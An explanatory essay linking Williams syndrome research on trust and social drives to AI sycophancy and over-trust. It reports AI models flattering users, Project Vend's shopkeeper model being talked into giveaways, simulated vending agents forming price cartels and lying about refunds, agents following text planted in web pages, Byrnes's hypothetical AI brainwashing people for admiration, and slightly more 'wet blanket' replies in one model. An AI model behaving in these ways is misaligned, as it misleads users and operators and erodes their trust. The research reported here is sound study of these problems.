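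*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) calls the boundary between those who receive sympathy and those who don't a "moral circle". The innate detectors reliably put family members inside it and leave bacteria outside. For cases in between, much depends on culture and the people around us. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do.

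Williams syndrome doesn't fit neatly into this pair of errors. A stranger is a person, so sympathy for one is not a false positive, even if the stranger turns out to be a thief and trusting them was a mistake. People with the syndrome clearly trust more widely than most people do, but that doesn't mean they care about anything that doesn't warrant it.

Researchers have not tested which of Byrnes's drives the syndrome alters, so any answer is an inference. The best match is the innate drive to think about and interact with other people, which Byrnes lists separately from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. A stronger version of this drive would explain why toddlers with the syndrome abandon a toy for the adult holding it, and why mice missing a copy of Gtf2i work so hard for social contact. Weak social fear might also lead the brain to register strangers as friends, which would make strangers'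 happiness and approval more rewarding even if sympathy and the wish for approval were no stronger than usual.

People with Williams syndrome may also have a strong drive for approval. Participants in Fisher's safety training, for example, worried about seeming rude, but many people without the syndrome would feel the same way.

Psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness and a lack of guilt, is the obvious example of social drives that are too weak. Sonne and Gash (2018), in *Psychopathy to Altruism*, place it on a spectrum that runs from selfish to selfless. In Byrnes's model, someone whose arousal barely rose around other people would get little reward from their happiness or approval, and so would have little reason to learn to care about either. People with psychopathy can be intelligent and know the rules, which suggests that intelligence and teaching aren't enough to produce concern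 for others. Williams syndrome mainly increases interest and trust, while psychopathy mainly reduces concern, so the two aren't opposite ends of the same scale. Psychopathy also has no single known genetic cause, so it provides less evidence about how genes affect values.

### Racial bias in children with the syndrome

In 2010 Andreia Santos, Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and Christine Deruelle published a study suggesting that social fear affects which attitudes children pick up from the people around them. They tested 20 white children with Williams syndrome, aged 7 to 16, and 20 typically developing white children with similar backgrounds and mental ages.

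National Geographic's *Williams syndrome children show no racial stereotypes or social fear* describes the test, a picture book for young children. Each page showed two people who differed in skin colour or gender. The researcher told a short story that described someone favourably or unfavourably, and the child pointed to the person they thought it was about. An answer counted as pro-white if the child chose the light-skinned person for a good description or the dark-skinned person for a bad one.

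The typically developing children gave pro-white answers 83% of the time. The children with Williams syndrome did so 64% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected of a child with no preference. Both groups were biased on the gender questions, so the children with the syndrome were not just pointing at random. The more able children among them also answered the same way as the less able ones.

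According to the abstract reprinted in MindBlog's *William's syndrome* (2010), racial and gender stereotypes develop through separate processes, and social fear plays a part only in the racial ones. A child who is wary of unfamiliar people may come to prefer those who look like their family. Most children live with both men and women, so the same wariness would give them little reason to divide people by gender.

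If this is right, an innate drive can affect what a child learns from a culture. It would also mean that the ordinary level of social fear is not necessarily the right one, because it contributes to children thinking badly of people who have done nothing wrong.

But many headlines went too far in saying that these children have no racial bias. The sociologist Aliya Saperstein told National Geographic that they were clearly less biased than the other children, but that a larger sample might have shown some bias. Their average of 64% was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, so its margin of error must have been at least 14 percentage points in each direction. The true average could therefore have been 78% or higher, close to the typical children's 83%. If the measured averages are taken at face value, the children with the syndrome still had about two fifths of the usual bias.

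The test also has problems, because the children could not say that a story fitted both people equally well, so a child with no preference still had to choose. Saperstein added that the answers might partly reflect what children know about other people's stereotypes. The psychologist Robert Livingston distinguished prejudice, which is a feeling, from stereotypes, which are beliefs. He thought these children might lack prejudice, but that very few people, if any, have no stereotypes.

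The role of fear is also uncertain. Autistic children show signs of racial stereotypes even when they have severe difficulties with social relationships, so learning stereotypes evidently doesn't require social skill. The Transmitter's *Williams syndrome precludes racial bias, study finds* includes the objection that fear and violence are not necessarily the main cause of racism. The study did not measure how afraid each child was of strangers, so it can't show that the least fearful were the least biased. Children who approach everyone may also get to know a wider range of people, which could reduce bias by itself.

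Meyer-Lindenberg planned to repeat the experiment with brain imaging. The closest follow-up used scalp electrodes while white participants judged whether each face they saw was a man's or a woman's. People with and without Williams syndrome both had larger brain responses to Black faces than to white ones, and the difference began as early as 115 milliseconds after the face appeared. People with the syndrome therefore do register race. This is compatible with the picture-book result, since someone can notice a difference without attaching any value to it.

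In Live Science's *Individuals with Rare Disorder Have No Racial Biases*, Meyer-Lindenberg points out that a system isn't wholly genetic just because a genetic change can disable it, and that racial stereotypes might also weaken if a culture reduced social fear. The same caution applies to the broader argument about where values come from, since an innate setting can influence a value without determining it.

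### Comforting, sharing and fairness

Live Science describes people with Williams syndrome as willing to put themselves in great danger to help someone. Experiments have found less dramatic results, with some kinds of kindness stronger than usual and others ordinary.

*The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* reviews an experiment on comforting and helping. When an adult pretended to have hurt her knee, children with Williams syndrome comforted her more than typically developing children or children with Down syndrome did. When she spilled some beads, children in all three groups helped without being asked. When she asked for help folding up a toy tunnel, the children with Williams syndrome helped less than typically developing children, probably because they find spatial tasks like folding hard.

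The extra comforting could come from stronger sympathy or from weak fear. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* cites research in which fearful children showed less concern for others, perhaps because someone else's distress alarms them. The mice that So and colleagues tested comforted their partners no more than normal mice did. This also points to weak fear, although the researchers acknowledge that such simple tests may miss much of human empathy.

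Sharing is a better test of values because the person who shares has to give something up. In *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness*, Foti and colleagues gave six sweets each to 17 people with Williams syndrome (average age 22, average IQ 48) and 20 typically developing children of about six with the same average mental age. Participants could keep the sweets or put some in a box for someone who was not in the room. The researchers had expected the group with Williams syndrome to give more, but the two groups gave about the same.

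After an adult showed both groups how to give, the people with Williams syndrome gave more than they had at first, and many gave away more than half of their sweets. The typically developing children gave less than before.

Foti and colleagues think people with the syndrome are more motivated to learn from others, even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. A desire for approval would produce the same result, because the adult's example shows what adults approve of, and an experimenter was at the table throughout. Or the participants may simply have copied what they saw. Letting them choose in private after watching the adult would help separate these explanations.

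In both cases of unusual kindness, the adult who prompted it was in the room, either with a sore knee or setting an example. When the only beneficiary was an absent stranger, the participants were no more generous than six-year-olds. This fits Byrnes's idea that social rewards depend heavily on detecting a person nearby, and it suggests that people with the syndrome respond more strongly to someone in front of them without valuing other people's interests more in general. Sacrifice could also explain part of the pattern, since giving away sweets means having fewer for oneself and comforting someone involves no such loss.

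Foti and colleagues tested fairness with 14 people with Williams syndrome and 17 typically developing children. The experimenter put treats on two trays, one for the participant and one for someone else. The participant could pull a green handle to accept the division or a red one to reject it, which left both people with nothing. Participants with the syndrome tended to reject an offer of one treat for themselves and four for the other person, as the typically developing children did. The researchers had thought those with the syndrome might accept it, because accepting was the generous choice.

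Both groups accepted the reverse offer, with four treats for themselves and one for the other person. In the United States, Canada, Uganda and China, children start to refuse that advantage at about the age of nine. The participants with Williams syndrome objected to unfairness against themselves but not in their favour, as is typical of six-year-olds. They were also not willing to accept just any treatment to please someone, since they could see and refuse a bad deal when it was laid out on a tray.

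There is less evidence about how people with the syndrome morally judge other people's actions. Blame often depends on what someone believed at the time. A cook who puts poison in the soup thinking it is salt has made a terrible mistake, but has not committed murder. According to Foti and colleagues, people with the syndrome have difficulty with most tests of understanding another person's false belief. If their moral judgements turned out to be unusual, weak reasoning about beliefs could be the cause, even if their concern for the victim is ordinary.

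### Objections to the argument

Because the deletion also affects intelligence, spatial skills, anxiety and the heart, it might alter social behaviour indirectly, without acting on social drives in particular.

Evidence from single genes partly answers this. Mice whose only genetic change is a missing copy of Gtf2i work harder for company, and the girl who kept both copies of GTF2I but lost most of the neighbouring genes didn't have the usual fascination with strangers. Several studies also compared people with the syndrome to others of the same mental age or with other developmental conditions. The argument can hold even if the genetic change is large, as long as it alters social drives directly. But "setting" is only a loose description, because an extra copy of Gtf2i doesn't make mice work less for company, as it would if the gene worked like a dial.

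A more serious objection is that unusual behaviour towards strangers doesn't imply unusual values. Two people who want friends and safety equally will act differently if only one of them believes that nearly all strangers are kind. *Abnormalities in early visual processes are linked to hypersociability* (2017) gives this reading some support by connecting the friendliness and unusual judgements of trustworthiness to differences in how the brain first processes a face. If people with the syndrome don't see the warning signs, their values could be the same as everyone else's.

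Mistaken beliefs are probably only part of the explanation. Fisher's participants followed the rule about strangers almost perfectly when practicing it, but they walked away from real strangers only about half the time. Toddlers with the syndrome also stay unusually close to their parents, whom they have good reason to trust. Both findings suggest that people with the syndrome differ in what attracts them as well as in what they believe.

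Being attracted to something is different from valuing it after reflection. All but one of the campers Fisher invited chose to take the safety training, so they presumably wanted to be more careful than they were inclined to be. Smokers who want to quit are in a similar position. The syndrome may change something closer to a craving than to a considered view of how to live.

Byrnes could reply with his argument that people reason about morality by trying out thoughts and keeping the ones that feel right, a feeling he says comes largely from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Considered views would then also depend on drives, though indirectly. This is plausible, but the results on sharing and fairness give it little support. People with the syndrome had an ordinary regard for their own share and gave an ordinary amount to someone they couldn't see.

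Those results also suggest that no single setting controls all social values. If one did, raising it should have made people with the syndrome more generous and more tolerant of unfair offers. It apparently did neither, although experiments with groups of 14 and 17 could have missed moderate differences. There are probably several social drives, and the deletion affects only some of them. In that case, the syndrome is evidence about trust, interest in people and perhaps comforting, but it leaves open how far fairness or generosity depends on innate settings.

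Williams syndrome shows that a genetic change can alter whom people trust, but a single condition can't show how sensitive human values are to genetic changes in general. Researchers study the syndrome partly because its effect on social behaviour is so striking, and they pay less attention to genetic changes that have little effect on it. Even people with the same deletion differ widely in how friendly they are, so other genes and experience must have a large influence. To estimate how often genetic changes alter trust, and by how much, researchers would have to compare many deletions and duplications, chosen without regard to their known effects on personality.

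## Do AI systems make similar errors of trust and approval?

No published work appears to compare Williams syndrome with the behaviour of AI systems. Byrnes comes closest, because he studies human social drives to design safe AI, but he starts from the drives people ordinarily have. Any comparison is therefore an analogy that the evidence may not support. The analogy concerns only how a tendency can be too strong for its purpose and doesn't imply that people with the syndrome resemble machines.

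An AI model makes an error of approval, which researchers call sycophancy, when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. It makes an error of trust when it accepts a claim or a request despite good reasons for doubt. A single reply can be hard to classify. A model that agrees with a user that the earth is flat may be pleasing the user or treating the user's word as evidence.

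### How training can reward pleasing people

Chatbots run on language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of writing. Developers then train the models further to make them useful assistants. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model behind ChatGPT first learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

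Users can immediately tell whether a response is pleasant, but they often can't tell whether it is correct, and they may have asked because they didn't know the answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people often preferred well-written sycophantic responses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for how much users like it, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If liking makes up 20% of the total score and accuracy the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66. The flattering reply wins once liking makes up more than about 29%. Two changes that each raised the share of liking by 6 percentage points would leave the honest reply ahead if made separately, but together they would put the flattering reply ahead.

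Something similar may have happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update that led the model to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company started withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

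The checks before release missed the problem partly because some of them also measured what users liked. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and relied on the users' response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment showing how much each change contributed.

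### Sycophancy from earlier in training

Yang and colleagues challenge the common view that ratings are the main source of sycophancy. They tested three small models with released copies from every stage of training. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. In another, a user described their beliefs and asked the model to choose between two positions. The third used requests for personal advice and measured how often the model validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise.

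Averaged across the three models, the results were as follows. "Preference training" means training on people's choices between responses.

| Behaviour | Before further training | After imitating example responses | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

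Most of the increase in sycophancy came from imitating examples. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

These findings don't entirely rule out ratings as a cause of sycophancy. Developers often use existing models to write the example responses, so if ratings had already made those models agreeable, the new model would learn to be agreeable from their examples. Large commercial models may also be trained much more on ratings than these small ones were. The findings are compatible with OpenAI's account, since a new training signal can make a model too agreeable even if much of its sycophancy was there already.

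The table also shows that sycophancy is more than one behavior. Imitating examples made the models better at standing by a correct answer but more likely to flatter.

### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a model friendlier has side effects. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained five models (Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten responses.

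The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. In the warm versions, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60% of the original error rate. The paper's summary gives 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst cases. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), a user asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might reply that it's fascinating how coughing can sometimes bring relief.

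The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users said they were sad but gave no opinion, the gap was 11.9 points.

When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so the training itself did not cause the warm models' errors. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests would probably not have noticed any damage.

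Agreeing with users explains only part of the effect, because the warm models made more errors even when the user had expressed no opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they write warmly, so a model that learns the style may learn the vagueness too. The rewriting could also have introduced errors that the researchers missed, since they compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. Commercial developers use more elaborate methods, so their warm models may not show the same increase in errors.

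### Sycophancy in 2026

Recent models do much better on simple tests of sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried several of these tests, such as objecting to a correct answer, on four models and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method. Validation is harder to eliminate. When asked for advice with an ordinary prompt, one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, validated the user 80% of the time, compared with 30% for human respondents. That comparison used only ten requests, so the exact figures are unreliable.

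*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), a much larger comparison, found a similar pattern. In the study, 1,500 people made a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. When the researchers sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, the average model was about as sycophantic as the study's chatbot.

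They found no sign that newer models were becoming more sycophantic. That is mildly reassuring, because early research had suggested that sycophancy might increase with model size. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study in which larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred.

It is less clear how much harm this level of sycophancy does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts they surveyed had predicted the reverse. Even a slanted adviser can mention a fact someone had overlooked, and people who expect flattery can discount it. A version prompted to be more sycophantic brought people together less, though it didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot.

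Advice about quarrels may be more dangerous. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a study in which chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm the user's point of view. Participants who got sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. According to Stanford University (2026), participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective, perhaps because the flattery came in neutral, academic language. A chatbot gets only one side of a quarrel, so it has fewer facts to correct the user with than it has in an investment problem. But comparing two chatbots doesn't show whether people would have judged better without either.

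The studies also differ on what users seem to want. People in the quarrel study liked the sycophantic advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer close to the level of validation users like best. If so, companies have little commercial reason to increase it, and perhaps little reason to reduce it.

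### A shopkeeper that gave too much away

The best-documented case of an AI model being too trusting comes from a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic let one of these models run the shop for about a month in 2025. *Project Vend* describes how the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through a messaging service. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Its instructions were to make a profit.

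Customers talked Claudius into many discounts. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube, and sold others for less than it had paid. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. But it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for help making harmful substances.

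Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a later phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Forcing it to follow procedures was among the most effective changes, and the shop began to make money.

Adding a second AI agent as a manager worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius, so it shared many of its weaknesses.

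Employees could still mislead the shopkeeper. One claimed, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the manager. Claudius accepted this and, after further confusion, announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive. That was clearly an error of trust, but the discounts look more like errors of approval, because nobody had to deceive Claudius to get one.

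Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful led them to act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This is plausible, but the company didn't compare Claudius with a model that had less of that training. Missing tools also explain some of the losses, since a shopkeeper with no record of costs will sometimes sell at a loss even without wanting to please anyone.

Later models have made nearly the opposite mistake in simulations. Andon Labs, which helped run the shop, also tests models in a simulated vending business. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, three earlier Claude models formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Claude Opus 4.8's only such misconduct was occasional price-fixing, but its business performed worse. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which an OpenAI model proposed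 a minimum price to its competitors and then undercut it.

These results suggest that a model can be obliging in one setting and ruthless in another. They don't show that the models would treat office customers harshly, because in the simulation they were told to maximise their bank balance and had no friendly colleagues asking for favours.

AI agents also read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, some of whom include text meant to mislead the agent. An agent that follows such text makes an error of trust without pleasing its user. This problem has become smaller. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* quotes an Anthropic employee who says that Opus 5 is very hard to mislead in this way and that, with additional safeguards, such attempts almost never succeed. Developers can evidently make a model more suspicious of text from strangers while keeping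 it polite to its user.

### Turning sycophancy down

The most direct remedy for sycophancy is to change what training rewards. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5, its next major model after the GPT-4o episode, with a reward signal meant to reduce it. A simpler remedy is to have chatbots turn a user's statement into a question before answering, which makes them less sycophantic, according to research by the UK's AI Security Institute reported by the Associated Press (2026).

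Researchers can also intervene inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations, and some traits correspond to a particular direction in those numbers. To find one for sycophancy, Yang and colleagues used 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and asks the model to choose answer A or B. They compared the activations for the answer that agreed with the user with those for the answer that disagreed. The method averages the differences:

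v = (1/450) × Σ (aᵢ − dᵢ)

Here aᵢ and dᵢ are the activations for question i with the agreeing and the disagreeing answer, and v is the direction. In all three models, adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model was running made it more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model less so.

Yang and colleagues cite research which found that directions like this, sometimes called persona vectors, are largely in place before developers start turning a model into an assistant.

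This direction is closer to a dial than anything researchers have found in Williams syndrome, but its effect may be narrow. It comes entirely from questions about opinions, so turning it down might not stop a model from flattering someone who asks for advice about a quarrel.

Reducing sycophancy could also make a model colder. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. The two models differ in many other ways that could explain this increase.

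Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. They consider it an open question whether a model trained this way can stay both warm and honest. People can do both, which is some reason for optimism. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found more sycophancy less useful, so there is little sign that reducing it would make models less helpful. However, their experiment did not include a version that was less sycophantic than usual.

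### An AI that wants admiration

A chatbot can be sycophantic without wanting anyone to like it, because training may have made agreeable responses more likely. Byrnes considers a hypothetical future AI that is far more capable than people and does have an approval drive, because its designers copied the human one. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents part of his thinking as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

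The pessimist warns that a powerful system wanting human admiration could get it more easily by brainwashing people than by deserving it. It could then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. Ordinary people lack that power, and the possibility of shame also restrains them. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to be dishonest, he pictures someone catching him. A system certain that nobody could catch it would lack that restraint.

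The optimist replies that a drive for approval also leads people to take pride in their own conduct, and that this pride gives them no reason to manipulate anyone. Someone may behave well because of how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, whose opinion they can't change. They care about acting in a way they can be proud of, whatever anyone ends up thinking.

The pessimist argues that pride needs occasional contact with people who can really approve or disapprove, and that people with unchecked power tend to start behaving badly. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist also suggests that designers might be able to remove the need for outside checks. Byrnes writes that he went back and forth on the problem for a long time.

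Pride and the pursuit of admiration are different motives, as the optimist says, but whether pride is good depends on what a system is proud of. It could take pride in how much people love it. Byrnes recognises this, and tentatively favours an AI that takes pride in finding the truth and is willing to disagree with people, which would make it nearly the opposite of a sycophant. Nobody knows how to build such a system reliably, and the argument relies on how pride works in humans, who have never had anything close to the power he imagines an AI having.

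### How far the analogy holds

The closest parallel is that a useful tendency can go too far. Users' ratings are often a helpful signal, but in April 2025 they seem to have gained too much influence over GPT-4o. Friendliness can also lead to harm in both cases, though people with Williams syndrome bear most of the risk of their own openness, while a chatbot's users bear the risk of its warmth and sycophancy.

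The analogy is much weaker on which social tendency is excessive. Williams syndrome mainly affects how readily people approach and trust others, and there is little evidence that it strengthens the wish for approval. For AI models, the evidence is strongest on approval, with several large studies of sycophancy. The best-known evidence on trust comes from one office shop, where customers were trying to trick the model running it.

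Models also have no genes and no childhood, and nobody has shown that they have anything like social fear. A researcher studying Williams syndrome can ask whether the deletion changed a drive or what the person learned. It is hard to ask this about a language model, because training produces all of its behaviour. The closest equivalent to an innate drive is probably the reward developers choose, since Byrnes thinks innate drives work as rewards in the brain. But the small models that Yang and colleagues tested had become sycophantic largely by imitating text, before developers rewarded them for anything.

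Different kinds of sycophancy don't rise and fall together in AI models, as they should if a single social drive were responsible. The same stage of training made models flatter users more but abandon correct answers less. Several separate habits, learned from different parts of the training, would explain this better than one excessive drive.

Some of the reasoning about Williams syndrome is still useful for AI. Researchers can't tell from how often someone approaches strangers whether that person has a low threshold for approaching them or misreads danger. Similarly, they can't tell from how often a model agrees with users whether it doesn't know the right answer or knows it and gives way. They can separate these by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. This is much easier with a model than with a person, who would remember being asked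 the first time.
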